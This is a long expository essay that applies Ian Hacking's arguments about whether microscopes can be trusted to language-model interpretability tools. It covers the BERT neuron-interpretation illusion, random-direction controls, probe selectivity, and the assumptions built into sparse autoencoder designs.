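# Interpretability tools as theory-laden instruments for observing language models

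## Hacking's question about microscopes, put to language models

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its output by examining the computation inside it. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes, through a long series of layers, a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. Training produces the procedure it follows by adjusting billions of numbers until the predictions are good. Nobody writes that procedure by hand, so researchers have to work out afterwards what the numbers do. One of their instruments is the probe, a small classifier that predicts a chosen property, such as whether a sentence is in French, from the values the model computes as it processes text. Another is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds those values from a few active units out of a large learned set. Researchers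 also use interventions, in which they change some of the values while the model runs and observe the effect on its output.

Researchers often compare interpretability tools to microscopes, and philosophers have argued for decades about what a microscope entitles anyone to believe. In *Microscopes*, a chapter of *Representing and Intervening*, Ian Hacking (1983) asked how biologists can know that something in the image is also in the specimen, rather than an artefact of the instrument or the preparation. He thought that they usually can. Whether his reasons for thinking so also apply to language models depends largely on a condition that he mentioned almost in passing.

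### Observation and theory

An observation is theory-laden when it depends on assumptions that the observer holds or that someone built into the instrument. The French physicist Pierre Duhem described this in 1906 by imagining a visitor to a laboratory who sees an iron bar swinging, while the physicist says he is measuring the electrical resistance of a coil. The visitor could not arrive at the physicist's description just by looking more closely. Norwood Russell Hanson went further in 1958. Tycho Brahe believed that the sun circles the earth and Johannes Kepler believed the reverse, and Hanson held that the two men, watching the same dawn, would in an important sense see different things. Thomas Kuhn added historical cases in 1962, including Uranus, which astronomers recorded as a star many times before anyone took it for a planet. The worry is circularity, since an observation that already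 assumes a theory is poor evidence for that theory. Two camps with different theories may not even agree on what they observed.

### What a microscope entitles us to believe

In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen defended a view he named constructive empiricism. It holds that science aims at theories that are right about everything observable, and that a person can accept such a theory while staying agnostic about the unobservable things it mentions. The view needs a border between the observable and the unobservable, and van Fraassen drew it at the limits of the unaided senses. Jupiter's moons count as observable because a traveller could go there and look, but a blood platelet does not, because nobody can shrink to its size. He concluded that we do not see through a microscope. He later softened his position slightly. Larraín (2024) recounts in *Should We Believe in Cells,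 or Just Remain Agnostic About Them?* that in 2001 van Fraassen classed microscope images with rainbows, which anyone can photograph but are not pictures of a thing. By 2008 he allowed that microscope images might be copies of something real, but he insisted that staying neutral is not irrational.

Hacking answered by looking at laboratory practice. He granted that suspicion of microscopes had once been sensible. Xavier Bichat, often regarded as the founder of histology, would not have one in his laboratory in 1800, when lenses blurred every point and fringed it with colour. As late as the 1860s, microscopists were still disputing whether certain globules, which were in fact artefacts, belonged to living tissue. Hacking was interested in how such disputes get settled, and his main example comes from blood.

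Under a low-powered electron microscope, platelets show small dots. Biologists call them dense bodies, which means only that they are dense to electrons and appear without staining. They might play a part in the biology of blood, or the electron microscope might be producing them. To find out, a technician fixes slices of platelet on a tiny metal grid with lettered squares and takes electron micrographs. The technician then selects slices in which the dots form a striking pattern, applies a fluorescent stain, and photographs them under a fluorescence microscope. The letters ensure that both pictures show the same part of the same cell. For example, the dots in square P have exactly the same arrangement in both.

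The electron micrograph records electrons that passed through the specimen, while the fluorescence micrograph records light that a dye re-emitted, and the two processes have almost no physics in common. If each were producing its own artefacts, it would be, in Hacking's phrase, a "preposterous coincidence" for the artefacts to match repeatedly. Richard Skaer, who taught Hacking the technique, had expected to prove that the dots were artefacts, but knew he was wrong within five minutes of examining the finished pictures. The match supports only the narrow conclusion that the dots belong to the platelet. Nobody needs to know what dense bodies are or what they do to draw that conclusion, and it does not matter that some other techniques fail to reveal them.

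Hacking also argued from the example of a tiny metal grid. Its makers draw a large grid in pen and ink, letter the squares, shrink the drawing photographically until it is barely visible to the naked eye, and deposit metal on the result. Almost any kind of microscope then shows the same letters. The observer already knows what the grid looks like, because people made it that way. Hacking wrote that to doubt the image, one would have to suppose that a dozen unrelated physical processes all happen to make something that isn't a grid look like one.

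According to Larraín, van Fraassen objected that microscopists may have calibrated one instrument on the other, in which case the instruments' agreement proves little, and that the argument from the grid is circular. The charge of circularity has some substance, since Hacking says we know the manufacture is reliable because we can check its products with a microscope. The objection about calibration has little force against Skaer, who was hoping the two pictures would differ. But it is a good general warning, because people who adjust a new instrument until it reproduces what the old one showed cannot count the match as a second piece of evidence.

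Hacking never rested everything on coincidence. He closed the chapter with a longer list of grounds for conviction:

- Microscopists have removed many aberrations and artefacts, have learned to disregard others, and keep looking for more.
- They can interfere with what they see. A biologist pushes a hand-made glass needle through a cell wall, turns a screw, and watches fluid ooze into the very part of the cell that the image showed.
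- Instruments that use quite different physical principles show much the same structures in the same specimen.
- Microscopists understand most of the physics behind the instrument, although Hacking gave this "a relatively small part" in their conviction.
- Biochemistry confirms that the structures in the picture have distinct chemical properties.
- A large number of low-level generalisations about cells and preparations fit together, and let people control and create what they see.

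Larraín gives a good example of microscopy agreeing with biochemistry. Peroxisomes are small bodies inside cells that contain the enzyme catalase. When researchers gave cells a drug that affects fat metabolism, electron microscopy showed many more peroxisomes. In a second measurement that did not involve a microscope, researchers broke the cells open, spun the contents in a centrifuge, and found more catalase activity in the portion that holds peroxisomes.

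Even so, agreement between instruments is an excellent reason for belief but "not conclusive reason", as Hacking put it. He compared it to seeing dark patches on a hot road. If they stay in the same place when you look from several angles, you conclude that they are puddles and not a mirage, but you may still be wrong.

### The condition that makes it work

A follower of Duhem could reply that all this observation still depends on theory, since hardly anyone could have invented an interference microscope without a wave theory of light. Hacking agreed that people need theory to build a microscope but denied that they need it to use one. Most biologists know too little optics to satisfy a physicist, but they learn by practice to ignore the fringes that some microscopes put around things. Hacking also described a case in which the theory of an instrument turned out to be wrong. Users of the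 field emission microscope had believed that its pictures of large molecules were, in effect, shadows, but physicists later decided that diffraction produced them. People kept trusting the pictures, and Hacking thought they were right to do so.

Hacking's condition is that whatever physical theory remains in the observation is "entirely independent of the cells or crystals being studied". The designer of a lens assumes nothing about whether platelets contain dense bodies, so dense bodies in the picture can't be a product of such an assumption. By contrast, a microscope whose software rebuilt every cell out of round granules, because its makers were convinced that cells consist of granules, would show granules in every cell. Its pictures would be no evidence that cells consist of granules, even if they do, and a second microscope with the same software would add none.

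Even in biology, the condition holds only roughly. A fluorescent stain works by attaching to particular substances, so choosing one involves some assumptions about the cell's chemistry. It doesn't involve assuming that the dots exist.

### Exact readings, disputed parts

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, and this list, a vector, is an activation. In a large model it has thousands of entries. One entry is the output of one neuron. Since a list of *n* numbers fixes a point in a space of *n* dimensions, researchers also speak of directions, meaning lines through that space. To read an activation **a** along a direction, take a vector **v** of length one that points along the line, multiply the two lists entry by entry, and add up:

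**v** · **a** = v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ + … + vₙaₙ

A single neuron is one special direction, the one for which **v** has a 1 in one place and zeros everywhere else.

Suppose a model had only two neurons, and its activation on some token was (3, 1). This is 3 units of the first neuron and 1 of the second. The same activation can be described along two other directions at right angles, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). The readings along these are 2.6 and 1.8, and 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) + 1.8 × (0.8, −0.6) gives back (3, 1) exactly. Both descriptions are complete and correct. Only the way later layers use the numbers could favour one description over the other, and the numbers alone do not show how they are used.

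Interpretability avoids the errors that a smeared lens or a poisoned cell can cause in microscopy. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that observations of a network are "exactly precise" and its experiments perfectly repeatable. But researchers want to find features, the properties of the input that the model is supposed to represent internally, and the measured numbers don't show these directly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare features to subatomic particles, unseen things that one has to posit and then look for. Theory enters when researchers divide the activation into parts and name them.

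The language of microscopy goes back at least to Chris Olah and colleagues, whose essay *Zoom In* (2020) compared the study of neurons and their connections to moments when a science advanced by moving to a finer scale. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, repeat its comparison of features to cells, as the basic units from which the rest is built. The comparison is optimistic, because a cell has a visible boundary and a biologist can point to one before having any theory of it, whereas the word *feature* has no such settled referent. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things that researchers have meant by it: single neurons, directions, the units of a sparse autoencoder, and the nodes of a circuit, which is a subnetwork that accounts for some behaviour. Each usage assumes something different about what makes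 a part intelligible.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, question whether there is one right way to divide a model's activations into units. Their example is feature splitting. A sparse autoencoder yields fewer, coarser units or more, finer ones depending on the experimenter's choices, and researchers have no principled way to decide between the results. Many treat this as a defect to fix. Williams and colleagues suspect that the search for a single true decomposition is a mistake, and would judge decompositions by how well they support prediction and intervention. If they are right, two tools that divide an activation differently need not contradict each other, much as a map of organs does not contradict a map of cells. But disagreement between tools would be harder to learn from than it was for Skaer, who knew that dots in one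 picture and none in the other would mean failure.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi explicitly discuss theory-ladenness. They write that anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder is committed to the theory that features are rarely active and that the model encodes them linearly, as directions (the linear representation hypothesis). The details of the autoencoder's design add further assumptions. One common design keeps only the most strongly active units and sets the rest to zero, which assumes that a feature is seldom both weakly active and important. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think even a better method would need such assumptions, because learning without labels cannot separate the factors behind data unless one assumes something about their structure.

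In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) begin their principles with Principle 0, that every inference depends on measurement. Their examples include activation patching, an intervention that replaces part of an activation with its value from another input. Its results can change depending on how the experimenter corrupts the input and which score measures the effect. They also ask researchers to treat the choice of neuron, feature or circuit as a hypothesis, since researchers who get promising results at one level are tempted to assume that the model is organised at that level.

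Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, see the search for the one true algorithm inside a network as a type of scientific realism. Citing van Fraassen among others, they favour a pragmatic view, on which an explanation is a useful model for prediction and control. *Case Study*, an undated web page on probing, shows how a realist and a pragmatist would word the same finding. The realist would say "The model represents syntax depth", while the pragmatist would report that a linear classifier reaches 85% accuracy on syntax-depth labels from layer 6. The accuracy alone supports only the second wording. Artefacts still matter to the pragmatist, because someone who only wants to control a model needs to know whether changing what the probe found will make any difference.

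### Where the tools fail the condition

These papers establish that interpretability tools carry theory. Drawing on Hacking's chapter, this report adds that it matters what the theory is about. Some of it concerns only the instrument, as optics does for a microscope. A researcher who reads an activation trusts the chip's arithmetic, which has no bearing on whether the model represents syntax. A sparse autoencoder, however, assumes that features are sparse and linear, which is a claim about the model itself and part of what the researcher hoped to find out. A probe involves a milder version of this problem, since somebody has to choose the property before training the classifier. In this respect both tools resemble the microscope that rebuilds cells from granules more than the one that showed Skaer his dots. But a probe can fail to find its property, and the sparse autoencoder's assumption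 may well be true of a given model. Theory-laden readings are therefore not all artefacts, though they need support that doesn't depend on the theory built into them.

Hacking's grounds for trusting microscopes carry different weight when applied to language models. Agreement between instruments was strong evidence in the platelet case because electron and fluorescence microscopes rely on almost entirely different physical processes. Agreement between two interpretability tools that both look for directions is weaker evidence, because they share the assumption most in need of testing. Understanding the instrument, which matters little to the biologist, matters a great deal here because researchers cannot discount an assumption without knowing that it is there. Interference is far easier than with a glass needle, since researchers can alter any activation at any point in the computation, as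 precisely as they like.

Researchers still have to decide what to call a thing once they have found it. In March 1947 *Life* magazine printed an electron micrograph with the caption "the first photograph of the gene". Hacking reports that the molecular biologist Gunther Stent thought the caption made no sense given what anyone then knew about genes. The photograph itself could still have been accurate. Similarly, researchers can read a single neuron's activation to the last decimal place, but they still have to interpret what it represents.

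## BERT neuron 221: one neuron, several apparent meanings

The simplest way to find out what a neuron in a language model responds to is to run many sentences through the model and read the ones that give the neuron its highest values. If those sentences have something in common, the neuron may have learned to detect it. Researchers had already used this method on image networks and found neurons that seemed to respond to particular objects. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) applied it to BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT learned by filling in hidden words rather than by predicting the next word, but it computes activations layer by layer, as other language models do.

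Neuron 221, in the last of BERT's twelve layers, seemed to have a different meaning in each of three datasets that Bolukbasi and colleagues gave the model. Among 164,246 questions from the website Quora, those that activated it most were about songs, such as "What is the meaning behind the song 'Angel' by Eric Clapton?" Among 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia passages, the top ones began with a date and reported an event, such as Everton football club's talks about a new stadium in June 2006, or an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber in September 1940. Among 198,085 sentences from novels, the top ones described people taking things out of containers or clothing, such as a document from a briefcase, a business card from a pocket, or a walkie-talkie from a coat.

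The method accurately measured neuron 221's high values on questions about songs, but the idea that the neuron stands for songs was an artefact of the corpus, the collection of texts the researchers happened to use. Skaer's two microscopes had shown the same dots in the same places, whereas here one method gave three unrelated interpretations of one neuron. A defender of the method could reply that the neuron responds to all three things, so Bolukbasi and colleagues needed a control to see whether that was plausible.

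### Random directions look just as meaningful

They added 203,736 sentences from a random sample of Wikipedia, for a total of 624,712. They represented each sentence in a common way, by the last layer's activation at a marker that BERT places at the start of every input. This activation is a list of 768 numbers, one per neuron. They sorted the sentences by single neurons and also by random directions, which mix all 768 neurons in arbitrary proportions and which there is no reason to expect the model to use.

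Two annotators then looked at each set of ten sentences and recorded any property that at least three of the sentences shared. They knew which corpus the set came from, but not whether its sentences were the top ten for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction, or drawn at random.

| Source of the ten sentences | Number judged | Both saw a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
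| Top of a neuron | 25 | 20 (80%) | 3 (12%) | 2 (8%) |
| Top of a random direction | 33 | 27 (82%) | 0 | 6 (18%) |
| Random draw | 29 | 4 (14%) | 14 (48%) | 11 (38%) |

The patterns were also about as strong for neurons as for random directions. When annotators found one, it covered an average of 6.8 of the ten sentences for neurons and 6.9 for random directions, compared with about 5 for randomly drawn sentences. The neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each across the four corpora, so neuron 221 was typical.

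The top sentences are more alike than sentences picked by chance, so annotators were mostly seeing real patterns. But this likeness is no evidence about the neuron, because the method finds a meaning in 80% of neurons and 82% of random directions. It therefore cannot distinguish a unit that the model uses from an arbitrary mixture that the researcher made up. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) had already reported a similar result in image networks, where the handwritten digits with the highest readings along a random direction share features, such as a loop at the lower left, just as the top digits for a single neuron do.

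None of this proves that BERT's neurons are meaningless. BERT might store its concepts along directions that don't line up with single neurons, in which case a neuron would mix concepts as much as a random direction does.

### Where the patterns came from

Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion partly to the corpora. A linear classifier could usually identify a sentence's corpus from its activation alone, so each corpus occupies its own region of the activation space. The sentences furthest along a given direction therefore lie in a different region for each corpus.

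That explains why the patterns differ. To explain why there are patterns at all, they pointed to local coherence, meaning that BERT gives similar activations to similar sentences. By analogy, ten towns at the north-eastern edge of France probably share a regional accent because they are close together, and ten at the north-eastern edge of Spain probably share a different one. This doesn't make north-east the direction of either accent, because towns grouped at any other edge would give similar results.

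To test this, they checked whether the top ten sentences are as close to one another as each is to its nearest neighbours in the full space. They measured the overlap between histograms of the two sets of closeness values, on a scale from 0 to 1. This locality score averaged 0.026 for directions that annotators had found meaningful and 0.010 for the others (p = 0.0004). The difference supports the explanation, but both scores are so low that it is hard to say how much of the patterns local coherence accounts for.

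One of the six annotators reported 0.56 patterns per direction and another reported 1.6, so what they saw probably also depended partly on who was annotating.

The illusion persisted when Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the 1% of Quora questions that lay furthest from the rest, and even when they removed the furthest 10%, so a few odd sentences topping every list can't fully explain it. Odd questions did take many of the top places. The furthest 1% took 48% of all the top-ten places, and a single question about a Dr. Dre lyric appeared in the top ten for 56 neurons.

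### Meanings that hold in every corpus

The study also looked for directions with a stable meaning. It distinguished three ways in which a model might represent a concept such as mathematics:

- A **global concept** has a direction along which it becomes steadily more common, whatever the starting point.
- A **dataset-level concept** also has a direction, but one that works only in the region where a particular corpus lies.
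- A **local concept** is just a cluster. Sentences about mathematics lie near one another, but there is no direction along which they become steadily more common.

A list of top sentences can't separate these. It can even hide a global concept, because most sentences involve several concepts. If a direction lined up with ten global concepts, its top ten sentences might include one example of each and appear to have nothing in common.

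Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore used the whole range of activations. For each neuron, they divided a corpus into five equal groups, from lowest to highest activation, and counted how often a given word or symbol appeared in each group. They did this for the 915 tokens that occurred at least 100 times in every corpus. They called a change monotonic if the count rose at every step or fell at every step. Five counts in random order would be monotonic 2 times in 120, or 1.7% of the time.

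Between 23% and 30% of neuron and token pairs changed monotonically within a single corpus, but only 1.9% did so in all four. By chance, 1.7% of pairs would be monotonic in any one corpus, and about one in 13 million would be monotonic in all four. Even if the trends within each corpus were real but unrelated across corpora, only about 0.06% of pairs would rise in all four or fall in all four, whereas 1.6% did.

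Some directions in BERT have a stable meaning, although most of the trends in any one corpus don't carry over to the others. The tokens that changed along the most neurons were the quotation mark and common words such as "can", "is" and "are", which suggests that the stable meanings concern grammar and style more than topics like songs or battles.

### What the method took for granted

Anyone who interprets a neuron from the sentences that activate it most assumes that the neuron represents one concept and that the sample of text is representative of the language. The researcher makes both assumptions before reading any of the sentences. The first is a claim about the model, so it is the kind of theory that Hacking's condition rules out. The second is easy to miss because a corpus of 164,246 questions seems large, even though it contains only questions.

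The study covers only one model and whole-sentence activations from one layer, with an informal look at layers 2 and 7. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, note that the study gives no confidence intervals. The groups within each corpus are small, and the results for the novels differed from the rest, with both annotators seeing a pattern in only three of six neurons and two of six random directions. Bolukbasi and colleagues also didn't change any neuron to see how this affected BERT's output, although that kind of test can produce illusions too.

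Later work showed that dependence on the sample is a wider problem. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained small models to match brackets, then simplified part of the computation, as researchers often do to make a model easier to understand. A version with only four dimensions in that part made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. The two diverged considerably on new arrangements, which the original handled almost perfectly, so anyone who studied the simplified version would have underestimated the model. Friedman and colleagues compare this to early research on the retina, which used simple bars and grids as stimuli. Some retinal cells respond only to an object that moves differently from its background, so experiments with bars and grids could not have revealed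 what those cells do.

### Trying descriptions on new text

Researchers dealt with the assumption of one concept per neuron largely by studying latents, the units of sparse autoencoders, instead of neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a 2024 report on the model Claude 3 Sonnet, compared random samples of 50 neurons and 50 latents. The neurons typically responded to several unrelated contexts, and the latents were much easier to interpret. But researchers still usually label a latent by reading its top examples, or by having a language model read them.

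Even with a perfect corpus, top examples can't show whether a description is too broad. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate this with an imaginary neuron that responds only to pets. Every picture that activates it also shows an animal, so "animal" scores as well as "pet" if a researcher checks descriptions only against those pictures. The mistake shows up only when the researcher tests an animal that isn't a pet, such as a bear. A popular compromise, mixing top examples with random ones, also failed their test for detecting overly broad descriptions.

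Researchers have tested descriptions of latents on newly written text since at least 2024. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, had a language model write texts to fit a latent's description, then measured whether the latent responded. Descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public database of such labels, succeeded between 9% and 75% of the time, depending on the model and layer. One latent, labelled as a detector of negative contractions ending in "n't", responded to "can't" but not to "won't" or "don't". Han and colleagues' own system proposes several descriptions, tests them on new texts and revises them, which raised the success rate to between 23% and 97%. These figures come from only ten latents per layer. *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which a latent with a label about third-person singular verbs in fact responded to the word "Hates" in film titles.

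Tests on generated text can mislead in the opposite direction. Oikarinen and colleagues show that they favour descriptions that are too narrow, since a text that fits a narrow description will usually activate the unit even if many other texts would too. Han and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Their descriptions were far better for writing texts that activate a latent, but usually only slightly better for predicting its activity on existing text.

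When a latent fails to respond, the description may be wrong or the latent may be unreliable. To separate these possibilities, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested latents without using descriptions. They showed a language model 15 passages that activate a latent, asked for ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new passages activated it. Most latents did well, but of 1,347 with high interpretability scores, 82 responded to half of the new passages or fewer, and 23 to a fifth or fewer. Blinded human judges rated 79% of the failed passages indistinguishable from the originals, against 83% of the passages that activated the latent. So a latent can have a clear pattern in its top examples and still fail to activate on much of the text that fits it. This can happen when a more specific latent, such as one for algebra, responds in place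 of a general one for mathematics. Average sensitivity also fell as autoencoders grew, from about 0.93 with 65,000 latents to about 0.86 with a million. Tian and colleagues had to leave out rare latents and those that need a long context, so they may have missed some of the worst cases.

Other researchers have tried to reduce the dependence on a corpus. *NeuronScope* (2026) allows a neuron several descriptions and pools examples from chat conversations and web pages. Pooling is weaker than comparing corpora because, in BERT, the top-ten activations for two corpora had no overlap 62% of the time, so a pooled list would often have come from just one of them. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write text that activates any given direction, instead of searching a corpus.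 The model activated 89% of the tested latents within eight attempts. But its texts were too similar to one another, and descriptions based on them covered only 38% of the passages that activate a latent, compared with 71% for descriptions based on corpus examples.

More varied text can expose a bad description, but it doesn't solve the problem of the random directions. Shi and colleagues describe a version of the random-direction control in which Korznikov and colleagues froze part of a sparse autoencoder at its random starting values and trained the rest. Automatic descriptions of its latents scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained autoencoder.

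## Probes and sparse autoencoders: what each assumes before it looks

If random directions look as meaningful as neurons, researchers need some other reason to single out a direction. Most of them rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that models encode features as directions or flat subspaces in activation space. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, write the activation **a** for a given text as a weighted sum:

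**a** = z₁**d**₁ + z₂**d**₂ + … + zₘ**d**ₘ

Each **d** is a fixed direction for one feature, and each z measures how strongly that feature is present in the text. For the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title", z would be above zero for tennis, for each player and for a one-sided victory, and zero for almost all other features.

There can be far more features than neurons. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to each other, so the feature directions must overlap, and a reading along one picks up a little of the others. Shi and colleagues explain that this interference is rare and small as long as few features are active at once.

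The hypothesis is appealing partly because it is convenient. A researcher could read a feature by multiplying two lists and change it by adding one list to another. The hypothesis would also help settle which of the many correct descriptions of an activation to prefer. Peng and colleagues prove that if the equation holds exactly, with at most K features per text and a rich enough variety of texts, no other decomposition is as compact. No other set of directions works with fewer than K per text, and any smaller set needs at least 2K for some texts. They compare this to inventing words. Someone who sees a tree beside a pavement every day might coin one word for the pair, but would then need two words, "pavement-tree" and "no-pavement", to describe a tree in a field.

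The proof doesn't show that any real model satisfies the equation. The strong form of the hypothesis, on which every concept has its own single direction, has counterexamples. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) varied one concept at a time in template sentences and plotted the activations of the language model Llama 3.1 8B. The days of the week formed a circle, as Engels and colleagues had found in 2024, and colours lay on a curved surface. When Bhalla and colleagues moved activations gradually from one concept value to the next, the model's output also changed smoothly, so the curves are probably not just artefacts of the plotting. A circle fits in a plane, so these results don't rule out the weaker form of the hypothesis, which allows flat subspaces.

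Features that depend on magnitude are harder to accommodate. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) cites the "onion" features that Csordás and colleagues reported in 2024. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence stored the token at each position at a different scale rather than along a different direction. These networks were much simpler than a language model, but they show that training can produce magnitude-based features.

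### Probes and control tasks

A linear probe classifies a sentence as French when **w** · **a** + b is above zero, where **a** is the model's activation vector and training fits the vector **w** and the number b to labelled examples. The researcher chooses the concept, and the probe finds a direction for it if a flat boundary separates French sentences from the rest. A more complex probe can draw a curved boundary, but it may learn the concept from the labels even if the model doesn't represent it. For instance, if the activations only identify each word, a powerful enough probe can memorise which words are nouns.

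John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a way to check whether a probe has memorised its labels in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). In a control task, the researcher assigns each word an arbitrary label, so that every "dog" might be a 7 and every "runs" a 3. The model cannot have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised them. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. They found that popular probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, were not selective. Probes predicted parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second, but probes on the second layer were much more selective, so the choice of measure affected which layer seemed to represent parts of speech better.

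Even a perfectly selective probe shows only that someone can decode the information, not that the model uses it. Suppose one neuron is 1 for French sentences and 0 for all others, but every later layer multiplies its value by zero. A probe would detect French without error, but the neuron would have no effect on what the model writes. Shi and colleagues therefore put a successful probe near the bottom of their scale of claims about a feature, while the claims near the top require an intervention.

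### What a sparse autoencoder presupposes

The designers of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) have to decide what concepts in general are like, though nobody has to name a specific concept in advance. From an activation **a**, the SAE computes an input for each latent, **w** · **a** + b, with a different **w** and b for each. A simple rule then turns these inputs into the latents' values z₁ to zₘ, most of which should be zero. The SAE uses these values to rebuild the activation as **â** = z₁**d**₁ + … + zₘ**d**ₘ + **c**, where **c** is a constant vector. Apart from **c**, this is the equation of the linear representation hypothesis, so the hypothesis is built into the SAE.

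Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss as small as possible, on average over many activations:

‖**a** − **â**‖² + λ(z₁ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt version. The second is a sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. Without the penalty, an SAE could copy every activation using almost any large enough set of directions, and nothing would favour the meaningful ones. But neither term measures whether the latents match the model's features. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, treats this as a separate question that needs its own evidence.

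The common designs differ mainly in the rule that decides which latents stay active. JumpReLU also penalises the number of active latents instead of the sum of their activations, and TopK needs no sparsity penalty because it fixes that number at K. Hindupur and colleagues derived the assumptions behind each rule.

| Design | Latents that stay active | What the design presupposes |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Those with an input above zero | A flat boundary separates each concept from the others |
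| JumpReLU | Those with an input above a learned threshold | The same |
| TopK | The K with the largest inputs | Concepts differ in angle, and all have the same number of dimensions |

Their argument starts from the region of activation space where a latent is active. For a latent to represent exactly one concept, this region must contain that concept's activations and exclude all others. A ReLU latent's region is everything on one side of a flat boundary, so if no flat boundary separates a concept's activations from all others, no single ReLU latent can represent exactly that concept.

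Suppose, for example, that three concepts lie along one direction **u**, with activations **u**, 2**u** and 3**u**. A ReLU latent with encoder weights **w** and bias b receives inputs of s + b, 2s + b and 3s + b, where s = **w** · **u**. The second input is the average of the other two, so if the first and third are zero or less, the second is too. This means no ReLU latent can be active for the second concept alone. The same holds for JumpReLU, with the threshold in place of zero. A single latent along **u**, with values of 1, 2 and 3, can still reconstruct all three activations perfectly, so the problem would not show up in the reconstruction error. A researcher who read only the latent's top examples would see the third concept and miss the other two.

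A TopK SAE keeps only the latents with the largest inputs. If every b is zero, doubling an activation doubles the input to every latent, so the same latents are kept. Such an SAE can distinguish concepts only by angle, so it too would fail on the three concepts along **u**. TopK also uses the same number of latents for every input, whereas ReLU and JumpReLU can vary the number. A concept such as truth may need one dimension, while the days of the week need two.

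Hindupur and colleagues designed an SAE, SpaDE, to allow for both curved boundaries and concepts of different dimension, and they report that it finds concepts the others miss. They doubt that any single design, including SpaDE, could suit all models, and conclude that an SAE "determines what can be seen at all".

### Tests with a known answer

For SAEs, the counterpart of Hacking's metal grid is synthetic data. Researchers choose the feature directions, mix them to produce artificial activations, and check whether an SAE recovers them.

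Lamsiyah and colleagues report one such test by Chen and colleagues (2026), with 128 features. A TopK autoencoder recovered 98.4% of them when K was 20, but only 23.4% when K was 50. This is worrying because nobody knows the right K for a real model, and reconstruction error is a poor guide because it generally falls as K grows. Bhalla and colleagues found a similar dependence on K in synthetic data made of curved shapes. Their SAEs represented the shapes most compactly at about K = 4. With a smaller K, unrelated shapes shared latents, and with a larger K, each shape was split among many redundant latents.

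Chen and colleagues' method replaces the assumption about K with one about how often features occur, and it still fails when that assumption is wrong. It recovered every feature when the assumption fitted the data, but only 3.9% when it didn't. Tests like theirs are also easier than the real task in one respect, because researchers build the data by adding up directions, which makes the linear representation hypothesis true of it. The hypothesis therefore can't explain an SAE's failure on these tests, and a pass shows only that the SAE works where the hypothesis is true.

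In the opposite kind of test, Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on transformers (the type of network behind modern language models) that had learned nothing, because their weights were still at their random starting values. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that in several settings, the average interpretability scores were similar to those for trained models. This control randomizes the model, unlike Korznikov and colleagues' control, which used partly random SAEs. The latents need not be meaningless, because even a random network tends to give the same word similar activations, and a latent that responds to one word is easy to describe. But such patterns come from the text and the network's basic structure, so a high score is not evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned.

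### Does agreement between autoencoders confirm anything?

Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that two SAEs trained on the same Llama 3 8B activations from different random seeds shared only about 30% of their latents. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained sets of three TopK SAEs on a small model, Pythia-70m, again with different seeds. They called a latent stable if both of the other SAEs had a latent pointing in a similar direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). About 64% of latents were stable when K was 64, 56% when it was 128, and 3% when it was 256. These figures may overstate stability, because all three SAEs were trained on the same text in the same order.

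The matches that Lim and colleagues did find are not due to chance, since no pair passed the threshold when they rotated one SAE's directions at random. Matched latents also responded to largely the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90 for the two smaller values of K.

Latents that don't recur across seeds may still reflect structure in the model. Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) found that SAEs trained with different seeds can learn different directions within subspaces that do recur. Bhalla and colleagues offer a geometric reason. If a model stores the days of the week on a circle, many different sets of directions describe the circle equally well. The plane containing the circle would then be part of the model's structure, but the directions an SAE uses to describe it would depend on the seed, so a researcher would be wrong to treat one of those latents as a unit of the model.

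When two SAEs trained from different random seeds learn the same latent, their agreement rules out the random start as its source, but little else. The SAEs still have the same loss, the same rule for choosing active latents and the same training text, unlike Skaer's two microscopes. If the linear representation hypothesis were false in some respect, both SAEs would be wrong in the same way.

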